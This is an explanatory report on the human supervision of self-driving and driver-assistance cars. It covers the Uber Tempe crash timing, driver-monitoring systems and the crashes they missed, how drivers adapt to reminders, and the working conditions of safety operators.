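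These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a steady speed, and it had an interest in showing that its product worked. The car was also at the edge of the system's speed range, which ended at 43 mph for pedestrians and cyclists. According to the NTSB, the system could slow the car by at most 28 mph to protect a pedestrian, which from 43 mph would leave it moving at 15 mph rather than under 10.

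However, a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the same conclusion. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The exact figure of 17 in 20 is less certain than the general finding that the standard equipment would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

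### Where the operator was looking

The car spent 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. The operator spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap, along the same stretch of Mill Avenue where the crash happened. At 44 mph a car travels about 1,700 feet in that time.

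In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the supervisor looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck* reported that Tempe police analysed the video separately and found that she had looked down for 31% of roughly the last 22 minutes. The two analyses cover different periods but largely agree.

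The operator told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface, a tablet on the dashboard. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes and that it had displayed nothing that needed a response. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers dispute which of her two phones she was looking at, which matters for the criminal case but doesn't change how much time she lost.

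The length of the supervisor's last glance down greatly affected how much time she had to intervene. She looked down six seconds before impact, while the car was finishing a long, gentle curve. If she had looked up after two seconds, she would have been watching the road as the car entered the straight section where Herzberg was crossing. After three seconds, she would still have had about 1.8 seconds to notice Herzberg and brake. She looked up after five seconds, when the car was about 60 feet from Herzberg and needed more than that to stop.

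### Working out the time budget

A supervisor's time budget is the time between when a hazard becomes visible and the last moment when taking over can still prevent the crash. In the Tempe crash, it depends on when an attentive person would have seen Herzberg and how quickly the car could stop.

The NTSB considered two starting points for measuring the operator's time to intervene. The first was 5.6 seconds before impact, when the radar detected Herzberg and the car was about 350 feet away. The operator had an unobstructed view of her, but drivers on a curve don't usually look outside their own lane, so even an attentive one might have missed her. The second was 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car, now 243 feet away, left the curve. By then Herzberg had just entered the lane to the left of the car's, where an attentive driver would normally look.

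Police braking tests showed that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 29.6 feet per second in each second. A speed of 44 mph is 64.5 feet per second, so:

- time to stop = 64.5 ÷ 29.6 ≈ 2.2 seconds (the NTSB gives 2.1)
- distance to stop = 64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

The NTSB subtracted the stopping time from the time to impact. It concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or 3.5 seconds after the radar detected her. It rounded this to a budget of "2 to 4 seconds". (Taking 2.1 from 3.9 actually gives 1.8, the figure that Kratter and Morrison use.)

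This method understates the time available. The car took 3.9 seconds to reach Herzberg without emergency braking, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. It travels 70 feet in the 2.2 seconds it needs to stop, whereas at a steady 44 mph it would travel about 140. Subtracting the whole stopping time therefore allows about twice as much road for stopping as the car needs. If a supervisor had braked 1.9 seconds after the curve, the car would have stopped about 50 feet short of Herzberg.

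Subtracting the car's 70-foot stopping distance from 243 feet instead leaves 173 feet, which the car covers in 2.7 seconds, and that is the last moment for braking. A supervisor who took 1.5 seconds to notice Herzberg and brake would have stopped in time by either calculation. One who took 2.3 seconds would have been too late by the NTSB's figure, but would actually have stopped with more than 20 feet to spare. Braking after three seconds would have been too late to stop in time, but the car would have reached Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39. Because brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, the supervisor actually had a little under 2.7 seconds.

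### Would an attentive supervisor have seen her?

Both calculations assume that an attentive person would have noticed Herzberg as the car left the curve. Tempe police were more cautious. An officer who knew what to look for could see a colleague standing in for her from 637 feet away. The police reduced this distance to allow for drivers who do not expect anyone in the road, and estimated that 85% of motorists would have seen her from 143 feet.

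The police calculated that an attentive operator could have stopped from there about 42.6 feet short of her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Kratter and Morrison object that this assumes a reaction time of only half a second, when the police's reference gave a range of 0.6 to 1.25 seconds. For a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, the police calculated that the car would still have been moving at 12 mph when it reached the point of impact.

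The car might still have missed her. Phoenix New Times reports that police also found braking would have given Herzberg an extra 0.57 seconds. She would have walked 2.64 feet in that time and needed only 2.1 to clear the car. With the slower reaction, the car would have arrived almost exactly that much later, so it would have passed about six inches behind her. That is very little room on which to base a conclusion. The lawyers also argue that she was walking faster than the police assumed, which would have widened the margin.

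The human-factors specialist Marc Green thinks even 143 feet is too generous. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, he points out that the police put their test pedestrian in the wrong place. When the car was 637 feet away, Herzberg was probably still on the median, where bushes may have partly hidden her. If the police had started from 350 feet and made the same reductions, they would have arrived at 79 feet. Green adds that someone walking steadily into a car's path stays at nearly the same angle in the driver's view, so the driver sees little movement until the last moment.

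| Point at which the supervisor notices her | Distance | Time left, subtracting stopping time | Time left, subtracting stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radar detection | 350 feet | 3.5 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| End of the curve | 243 feet | 1.9 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Police estimate | 143 feet | 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Green's adjusted estimate | 79 feet | none | 0.1 seconds |

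Green is right about the test pedestrian, but his figure of 79 feet is hard to accept. The 350 feet he reduces to reach it was the car's distance from Herzberg when the radar first detected her. The NTSB found a clear view of her at that distance but did not present it as the greatest distance at which anyone could see her, so it is a poor starting point. His argument about apparent movement is stronger, and it would apply to a driver who was watching the road.

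He also objects that the police used reaction times from people driving ordinary cars. A supervisor must also decide whether to intervene, because the car may be about to deal with the hazard itself. Someone who saw Herzberg at the end of the curve and gave the car one second to respond would have had 1.7 seconds left instead of 2.7. The car's slowdown for the right turn might then have looked like the start of a response. In the test-track experiments described earlier, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed into an obstacle they were looking at, so this hesitation could lead to a crash.

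The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, which seems about right. A supervisor watching the road and ready to brake would probably have saved Herzberg's life, though some attentive people would have reacted too late to stop.

### A warning that came too late

An operator who relied on the car to warn her had none of these time budgets. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. An alert at the moment the software recognised the emergency would have left less than a tenth of a second to react, because the car was then about 73 feet away and needed 68 feet to stop. One purpose of the one-second delay was to let the operator take control, but the system did not signal to her that the delay had begun.

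Volvo's warning, 2.5 seconds before impact, would have given the operator about 1.3 seconds to look up and brake, and the car would have braked automatically if she did not. Uber had switched both off, and some months earlier it had also removed the second operator from the car. Uber's own system warned the remaining operator too late to help, so she could have prevented the crash only by noticing Herzberg herself.

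## Attention monitoring, warnings and interface design

A camera filmed the Tempe operator looking down for about a third of her trip, but no system in the car responded. Many cars with driver assistance now have driver monitoring, which uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. If the driver seems inattentive, the car can issue a warning, slow down or turn off the assistance.

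### What the sensors measure

A torque sensor measures the turning force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. If it detects no force for a set time, the car displays a warning. In the hands-on mode of BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system, the first warning appears after 15 seconds, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

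The steering-wheel sensor does not track the driver's eyes, and a hand resting on the wheel may apply too little force to register. Quartz reports that in a month-long study of Tesla drivers, about half of the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's systems, some of whom said that Autopilot, the company's basic system, had switched itself off while they were supervising it. False alarms like these may teach drivers that the warnings are about the wheel and have little to do with the road.

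Torque sensing can also be very permissive. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Williston, Florida. It was the first fatal crash involving such a system that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB then asked six carmakers to find a better way to judge attention.

Most carmakers now use cameras that film the driver's face, while software estimates where the head or eyes are pointing. Ford's camera sits on the steering column. Its software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when looking at the windscreen.

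Before driver assistance, engineers could also judge drivers by how the car moved. Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, point out that this works less well as assistance takes over more of the driving. A car's speed, for example, does not indicate the driver's state when cruise control sets it. Ford's BlueCruise camera detects neither drowsiness nor impairment. Ford has a separate drowsiness detector, but it relies on variations in steering, so it works only when the driver is steering. A tired driver who switches on BlueCruise therefore loses the drowsiness detector just as the task becomes more monotonous.

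### Warnings, lockouts and stopping

BlueCruise gives its first warning when a driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. At 70 mph, the car travels more than 500 feet in that time. The warning is a message on the instrument panel, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at the panel. If a message alone doesn't work, the chime follows three seconds later. A continuous sound and a vibration come next, and finally the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

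Escalating warnings balance the need to reach inattentive drivers in time against the annoyance to attentive ones. A gentle first warning is less annoying, but each extra stage leaves the driver less time to respond. Stopping the car is a last resort for when the driver is asleep or ill, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is a dangerous obstacle to traffic behind it.

A lockout withdraws the assistance from a driver who repeatedly ignores warnings. Tesla introduced a one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera, according to *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The threat of suspension may deter drivers who like using the system. But a lockout applies only after repeated detected lapses, so it does nothing about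 the first lapse or any that the sensors miss.

### Two crashes that monitoring did not prevent

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, and killed its driver. The Ford driver was following directions to a charging station on the centre screen. Camera data show where he looked in the last five seconds:

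| Looking at | Duration |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.6 seconds |
| Road | 0.4 seconds |
| Centre screen | 1.0 second |
| Road | 0.2 seconds |

He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, yet the software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Each brief glance at the road had restarted the five-second timer. Longer looks away had triggered two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

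The car was also unlikely to prevent the crash, which left the driver as the main safeguard. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design to avoid braking for signs and bridges, and Uber had a similar concern about false alarms. The owner's manual does not mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but detected no hazard, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to react reliably in such conditions.

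Stricter criteria already exist. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, requires the following for its top marks:

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warns after 5 seconds | Warns after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Does not add them up | Warns after 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Restarting the count | A brief glance at the road | 2 seconds looking at the road |

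A system that met these criteria would have warned the San Antonio driver sooner about his longer looks away. It might also have detected his repeated short ones, unless he looked at the road for two full seconds between them. Nobody knows whether he would have responded in time.

Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in a Philadelphia work zone, killing both drivers. It was travelling at about 72 mph where the limit was 45. This Mach-E's driver received a warning 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds the software recorded her as looking towards the windscreen, and a photograph taken two seconds before impact shows her with both eyes open. She did not brake or steer. The NTSB concluded that she failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably from her phone.

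A camera can detect where a driver is looking, but a driver can look straight at a hazard while drunk or thinking about something else. In the test-track study described earlier, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed into an obstacle in plain view. The drivers were sober and seem to have been waiting for the car to act, but their eyes were on the road, so even a perfect gaze camera would have classed them all as attentive.

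Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the drivers and said it would give the NTSB's recommendations "serious consideration", according to Shepardson of Reuters. Alcohol partly explains the Philadelphia crash but not the one in San Antonio, where the impaired driver was the man in the stationary car.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

Drivers learn what a monitoring system reacts to. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, has studied this by lending people cars for about a month. In an early study with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement over the month, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. By then, the likelihood of a driver letting go of the wheel completely was over 12 times what it was in manual driving.

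IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a later study that gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used such a system. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%, Quartz reports. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, mostly by nudging the wheel, according to Malay Mail (2024). Sixteen alerts still escalated to a lockout.

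The fall in escalations shows that reminders change behaviour, and it may mean fewer very long lapses. But the drivers needed more reminders as the month went on, and they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each one. They had become quicker to respond to the reminders without becoming more attentive overall. The study had no group without reminders, so it can't show how far attention would have fallen without them. A second study with Volvo's system, in which 29 volunteers were distracted for about 30% of the time, suggests drivers are still often distracted despite reminders.

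The San Antonio driver illustrates the same problem. Earlier in his trip, BlueCruise twice prompted him to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within two seconds each time. These quick responses did not guarantee that he would be watching the road a few minutes later.

### Measuring what a safety operator has looked at

A camera that tracks only the driver cannot register whether they have noticed a particular pedestrian. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried to close this gap for safety operators by comparing the direction of the operator's head with the positions of nearby people and vehicles. Their method had five steps:

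1. An infrared camera filmed the operator, and software calculated how far the head was turned to the left or right.
2. Cameras and lidar on the vehicle located pedestrians and other vehicles. The researchers kept those within 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side, and within 45 degrees of straight ahead.
3. The software compared the direction of each object with the direction of the head. An object in a central band 10 degrees wide counted as observed, and one in a further 5-degree band counted half.
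4. It worked out the percentage of vehicles and the percentage of pedestrians that the operator had observed.
5. A clustering program, which sorts similar cases into groups, used these percentages and the mix of traffic to class the operator's attention as "regular" or "low".

In one lap with regular attention, 16% of the vehicle detections were in the operator's central band and 13% were in the outer band. Counting the outer band at half weight gives a total of 22.5%. In a low-attention lap, the figures were 0% and 6%, which give a total of 3%.

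Seven people took turns acting as safety operator on a route in Sydney, over 25 laps in total, and the researchers focused on one busy T-junction. All seven showed regular attention on their first lap, but only two maintained it on every later lap. The researchers linked the decline to automation complacency.

The evidence for that link is weak. Ten laps were classed as low, and the published results imply that five of those ten came from one person, who drove seven laps. People may also look around less at a junction because they have just been through it and know where to look. The clustering program divides whatever laps it receives into two groups, so "low" means lower than the other laps, not necessarily dangerously low. The researchers did not test whether people with low scores were worse at catching failures.

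The method also ignored eye movements and gave a parked car the same importance as a moving one. The team planned to add maps so that the software could distinguish a pedestrian on the pavement from one about to cross. The simpler standards that followed, Euro NCAP's criteria and the NTSB's 2026 recommendations, cover where drivers look and for how long, but not whether they have looked at each hazard. This makes them easier to test, but a driver who stares straight ahead could meet them while missing a cyclist at the side of the road.

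### Screens, posture and training

Designers can also make it easier for drivers to pay attention. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens recommend that no single glance away from the road last more than two seconds. Each of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the screen met that limit. The guideline is sensible for a single task, such as changing the radio station, but it does not limit how many short glances a driver takes in a row. A carmaker could reduce the need for these glances by having the car give directions aloud or show a simpler map while the assistance is on.

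The position of a warning also matters. After NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla enlarged the text of its attention warnings on two models and moved it higher on the centre screen, closer to the driver's view of the road. Watching the road is harder for safety operators, because their job can include reading the system's display. A spoken fault message would let them learn of a fault without looking away.

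Safety operators often ride with their hands just off the wheel and a foot over the brake. This could save a few tenths of a second when taking over, which is useful when the operator has two or three seconds to respond, but it does not help the operator notice the hazard. The Philadelphia driver's forearms were resting on the steering wheel, and she did nothing. In the test-track experiments, many drivers crashed even though reminders had kept their hands on the wheel.

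Drivers may supervise a system better when they share the steering than when they only stand ready to take over. Research that the NTSB cites found that drivers stay more engaged when the system lets them steer along with it, although the system then keeps to the lane less precisely. Drivers can feel that the system is imperfect, which discourages overreliance. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

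A company can also train supervisors with injected faults, making the system fail on purpose, usually on a closed course, so that the trainee has to catch the failure. People in the 1993 laboratory experiment caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied, which gives some reason to expect this training to help. But reliability in the experiment varied during the task itself, whereas training ends before the long, uneventful shifts begin. Uber's closed-course training did not keep the Tempe operator watching. Regular refreshers might have a longer-lasting effect, though a trainee who knows that a fault is coming will always be more alert than a supervisor on an ordinary shift.

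Telling people about a system's limits seems to achieve less. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in either Ford crash or in the driver-assistance crashes it had investigated earlier.

### Conversation as an aid to alertness

Talking can make a supervisor less sleepy without taking their eyes off the road. In Cockram and colleagues' Level 3 test-track study, described earlier, participants' average sleepiness rose from about 3.2 to 4.3 on a nine-point scale before some of them talked to an AI agent for two minutes. Those who talked to it then rated themselves less sleepy than those who did not. They gave this rating only about a minute after the conversation, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts.

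Cockram and colleagues review an earlier study in which a voice assistant spoke to drivers every three minutes during a 30-minute Level 3 drive. These drivers were less sleepy than drivers without the assistant and had no microsleeps. A follow-up found that drivers with the assistant were 39% more likely to complete a takeover successfully. In another study, a trivia game and a human co-driver both delayed fatigue.

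These results apply best to Level 3. A Level 2 driver or a safety operator has to watch the road throughout, and some people who talked to the agent said that doing so made it harder to focus on the road. A question about what is visible ahead is probably safer for them than a word game, but the sleepiness ratings are not enough to confirm this. Researchers would have to measure whether supervisors miss more hazards while talking.

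### What investigators and regulators have done

In every crash it has investigated involving a driver assistance system, the NTSB has found that the driver was inattentive because of overreliance on the system. After Williston, it investigated three more Tesla crashes, in Culver City and Mountain View, California, and Delray Beach, Florida. The Mountain View driver had been playing a game on his phone. In the other cases, investigators inferred inattention because the driver had enough time to react to an obvious hazard but did not. This is close to the circular reasoning that Dekker criticises. The gaze data from San Antonio provide much stronger evidence.

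The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA said SAE showed little interest. NHTSA continued the research alone but had set no standard by March 2026. The NTSB then recommended that NHTSA require effective monitoring in all new cars with driver assistance systems, including warnings when short glances away from the road add up. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles since July 2026.

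NHTSA has acted mainly by investigating Tesla. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analyzes 956 crashes, 467 of which the agency considered relevant. In 211 of these, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit the freedom Autopilot allowed drivers, and that this mismatch had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

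Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to change their software. The update included suspensions from Autopilot use, larger warnings and closer monitoring just after a driver switches Autopilot on. Tesla had updated nearly 99% of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA had opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the remedy worked. It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software, and in one test condition it could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

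The agency is also examining how Tesla's system alerts drivers to its limits, and in March 2026 it escalated an investigation of 3.2 million cars with Full Self-Driving. NHTSA (2026) found that in the crashes it had reviewed, poor visibility had impaired the cameras, and the system either failed to detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Without a timely warning, even an attentive driver may not realise that the car can no longer detect the vehicle ahead.

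Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos can't show how common this is, but if they are genuine, some drivers were still able to sleep after the recall.

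### Whether monitoring prevents crashes

There is fairly good evidence that monitoring changes drivers' behaviour. Drivers respond to warnings within seconds and learn to respond before the warnings escalate. Monitoring probably prevents some crashes, because long looks away are dangerous and warnings cut them short, but nobody has yet measured how many.

An IIHS comparison that the NTSB describes found that Nissan and BMW cars with driver assistance systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. This is evidence against a large safety benefit from the assistance systems, including any monitoring that came with them. However, the comparison didn't isolate the effect of monitoring, and the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, before many of the newer cameras that track drivers' gaze.

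Crash reports can't provide the missing evidence either. Tesla accounted for about 85% of the driver assistance crashes that carmakers reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, partly because its cars automatically notify the company of many crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post on an owners' forum. Comparing reported crashes would therefore make a company with incomplete crash records look safer. The reports also leave out cases where a warning made a driver look up in time to avoid a crash.

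Automatic emergency braking has stronger evidence behind it and works even when the driver doesn't respond. A US rule due to take effect for most new cars in September 2029 will require it to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph. At higher speeds it must activate, but the rule sets no minimum reduction in speed. The NTSB calculated that if the San Antonio car had begun braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. By one estimate, the lower speed would have reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%.

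A direct test of monitoring would compare crashes per mile in the same cars before and after a change in the warnings. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Tesla for the necessary figures: weekly mileage on Autopilot with and without the recall software, and the number of warnings in each group. Tesla released other safety updates at around the same time, so the comparison would have to account for their effects.

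## Staffing, shifts and pressure at work

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars carried two operators. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat and could see whether the first was watching the road. The tagger used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual. Wired reports that the pair ideally worked by call and response. The operator in the driver's seat called out a cyclist or a stop sign, and the tagger checked whether the system had detected it.

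### From two operators to one

In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. A dashboard tablet replaced the laptop, and the remaining operator used it to tag events. While the car was moving, the tablet accepted only tags that took one or two touches. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds, and Uber told operators to press one, if they could, to record whether the situation had been hazardous. The Tempe operator began her training as a tagger and switched to the solo job on 25 October.

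Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test vehicles, and that the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person. Some employees heard that the software was improving, and others that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, though Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor. Saving money and testing faster are hard to separate as motives, because a company that halves its crews can run twice as many cars with the same staff. Uber may have cared more about the speed of testing than about the wage bill. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators in Tempe, said that a solo driver would typically test only more mature software.

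The NTSB accepted that the tablet had made tagging easier, but found that the sole operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. A second operator could also have spotted a hazard, and was someone whose presence reminded the first of their responsibilities. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator took away a layer of safety, which mattered more because Uber had already weakened others. In the Tempe crash, the absence of a second operator was probably more important than the extra work, since the sole operator had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes.

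### Miles, loops and nights

Former employees told Wired that Uber's leaders wanted operators to "crush miles". Barentine called the mileage targets "pretty purposely outrageous". By late 2017 Uber was boasting of 84,000 miles a week, and in Arizona it ran 40 cars on up to eight shifts a day. A mile counts towards such a target whether or not the operator is watching the road.

The cars repeated the same few routes. The Tempe operator had driven her route more than 70 times, and some of her colleagues said they had to get used to doing the loops for hours with nobody to talk to.

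Uber changed its limits on this work when it resumed testing in December 2018:

| | Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum driving time | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat |
| Compulsory break | 20 to 40 minutes, after at most 4.5 hours | After 2 hours |
| Crew | One operator | Two operators |
| Fatigue policy | A memo to managers | A formal policy, with training |

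The earlier rules allowed an operator to watch the road for 4.5 hours without a break, though Bainbridge thought no one could keep up effective attention for more than about half an hour. Operators may have rested more often in practice, because Uber recommended a break every 2.5 hours and managers let people rest when they needed to. The new limit of two hours is still four times Bainbridge's figure.

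Neither set of limits would have taken the Tempe operator off the road before the crash, because she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Shorter shifts can reduce tiredness, but they do little to stop an operator from streaming a television show from the beginning of a trip.

She was also working at night. She had arrived home from her previous shift at 3:15 am, had about seven hours to sleep, and made a round trip to Tucson of more than 200 miles before starting work at 7:30 pm. The NTSB nevertheless found that fatigue was not a factor. She had more than 12 hours available for sleep before the previous shift, and the record of her glances suggests distraction.

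Uber's operators earned about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, a solidly middle-class wage in the area. Many had come from cleaning crews, delivery work or driving for Uber, and some were buying houses. Uber depended on operators to report lapses, but operators with that much to lose had a reason to keep quiet about them.

### Reporting oneself and one's colleagues

Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their colleagues. It fired Adam Caplinger, the Pittsburgh operator, after he reported himself for taking a photograph. It also fired Flavio Beltran, who had designed the office poster warning operators not to use their phones, after a colleague driving past saw him photographing a plane's contrail.

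Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, so the 18 cases could mean that most people obeyed the rule or that Uber caught few of those who didn't. Caplinger had forgotten his typing until he saw the video. People can report only the lapses they remember, so his case suggests that Uber missed many violations.

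Operators can report a colleague's behaviour only if they can see it, and Uber had just removed the second operator from the car. Nobody ever reported the Tempe operator, who had a clean disciplinary record and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

### Safety operators in China

*Work with AI and Work for AI* (Chu, Zong and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 people who had worked as safety operators for eight Chinese companies. Some worked alone and others rode with engineers. Their companies commonly judged them on mileage, working hours and, above all, accident rate. Eight of the interviewees said they could face punishment or dismissal after an accident.

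Companies also influenced when operators took over. Those that wanted data on how the software failed asked operators to wait longer, because an early takeover hides what the car would have done. Others told operators to act at the first doubt. Operators mostly complied when the risk was low but said they ignored company policy in an emergency, which can prevent harm only if they recognise the emergency in time.

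Test drivers in the United States have faced similar pressure. The Drive's summary of an October 2024 Business Insider investigation describes a Tesla team, Project Rodeo, whose test drivers trained to push the company's driver assistance systems to their limits.

Two-thirds of the Chinese operators thought their company's way of assigning responsibility was unfair. One explained that operators could be blamed for helping to cause a crash if they took over before it, or for failing to do their job if they didn't. If the car broke a traffic law, the operator's licence took the penalty points. One company offered money in compensation but could not give the points back. Several operators felt they had few other options, and one said he wasn't sure what he could do besides driving.

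Despite all this, 24 of the 26 operators said that supervising took much more attention than driving by hand, and few said their attention faded. This seems to contradict the laboratory evidence. Chu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the operators worked on busy city streets, their own safety was at stake, and they usually drove for no more than an hour at a time. They also acknowledge that operators may not have wanted to admit to neglecting their work. Interviews are better evidence about pressure than about attention, since even Caplinger would probably have described himself as attentive before he saw the video.

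### Hours and pay in newer American jobs

TaskUs, an outsourcing company, interviewed field operators, who take manual control of vehicles and help passengers. It found that they felt both pride and pressure, similar to the Chinese results, although TaskUs has a commercial interest in the work. Job advertisements give more detail about hours.

Tesla's *AI Safety Operator*, a June 2026 listing for a job in Chicago, specifies six to eight hours of driving a day, which is 1.5 to 2 times Uber's limit after the crash. It describes overtime as typical, and afternoon and night shifts pay 10% to 15% extra. Tesla's *Vehicle Operator Autopilot Texas Austin* listing includes a night shift from midnight to 8:30 am. Both jobs involve supervising a driver assistance system. Neither listing specifies breaks, which could make a large difference.

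The operator also has other duties. In Chicago these include starting and stopping the recording equipment, doing minor debugging and writing a detailed daily report. In Austin they include greeting riders and adjusting routes. Much of this can wait until the car is parked, but a rider who wants to change the route is likely to ask while it is moving. Uber had at least limited its operators to one or two touches of a screen.

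Pay has risen since 2018, at least before inflation. Monster's *AI Safety Operator*, an advertisement worded like Tesla's, offers $25.25 to $34 an hour. Avride's *Safety Driver* advertises a job in Austin at about $52,000 a year, or $25 an hour for a 40-hour week. Avride's operators alternate between supervising the car and driving it by hand, which might help because it breaks up the watching and keeps their driving skills in use.

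### Industry guidance

Several guidance documents cover safety operators. J3018, which SAE International first issued in 2015, covers road tests of prototype automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE, published a best practice in 2019 on how to select, train and oversee test drivers. The British Standards Institution followed in 2021 with PAS 1884, a guide to safety operators in trials. None of these binds a company unless a regulator or a contract adopts it.

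Uber rejected candidates with poor driving records, trained the rest for at least three weeks and made them pass a written test and a driving test. The Tempe operator met these requirements, but her attention failed later, when she was working alone and nobody was checking on her. Advice about crew size and oversight would therefore have been more useful to Uber than stricter entry requirements.

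### Monitors in robotaxis

Tesla's monitors in Austin usually rode in the front passenger seat, where they had a way to stop the car but no pedals. Fortune (2025) reported that other companies had also put employees in the passenger or back seat when introducing or testing a service. An employee in the back has a poorer view and is even further from the controls.

Tesla at first withheld its descriptions of crashes involving these cars. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduces the accounts the company later released, which cover July 2025 to March 2026. A monitor was aboard in every crash.

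| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped or creeping forward | 7 |
| The Tesla hit or scraped a stationary object while driving itself | 5 |
| The Tesla hit something while a remote operator was driving | 2 |
| A reversing car or a running dog hit the moving Tesla | 2 |
| The Tesla hit a kerb after a puncture | 1 |

A monitor could have done little to prevent the crashes in the first group. In one of them, the monitor was the person hurt and went to hospital. The five collisions with stationary objects are more revealing. The car hit a chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck, at speeds between 1 and 18 mph. An attentive driver would probably have avoided most of these collisions, but a monitor in the passenger seat would find some of the gaps hard to judge. For example, the car hit the tow truck with its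 left mirror, which is on the opposite side from the passenger seat.

Judging from Tesla's earnings figures, the monitored cars had probably covered about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. They had crashed 14 times, or about once every 57,000 miles. Motorhead counted 24 crashes without monitors, or about one every 80,000 miles. The software changed between the two periods, and a crash count leaves out every occasion on which a monitor stopped the car in time, so the higher rate with monitors does not mean that they made the cars more dangerous.

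Tesla's own account is more favourable. In July, the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Motorhead lists three crashes a month from May to July in robotaxis without monitors, so Tesla cannot have considered every crash notable.

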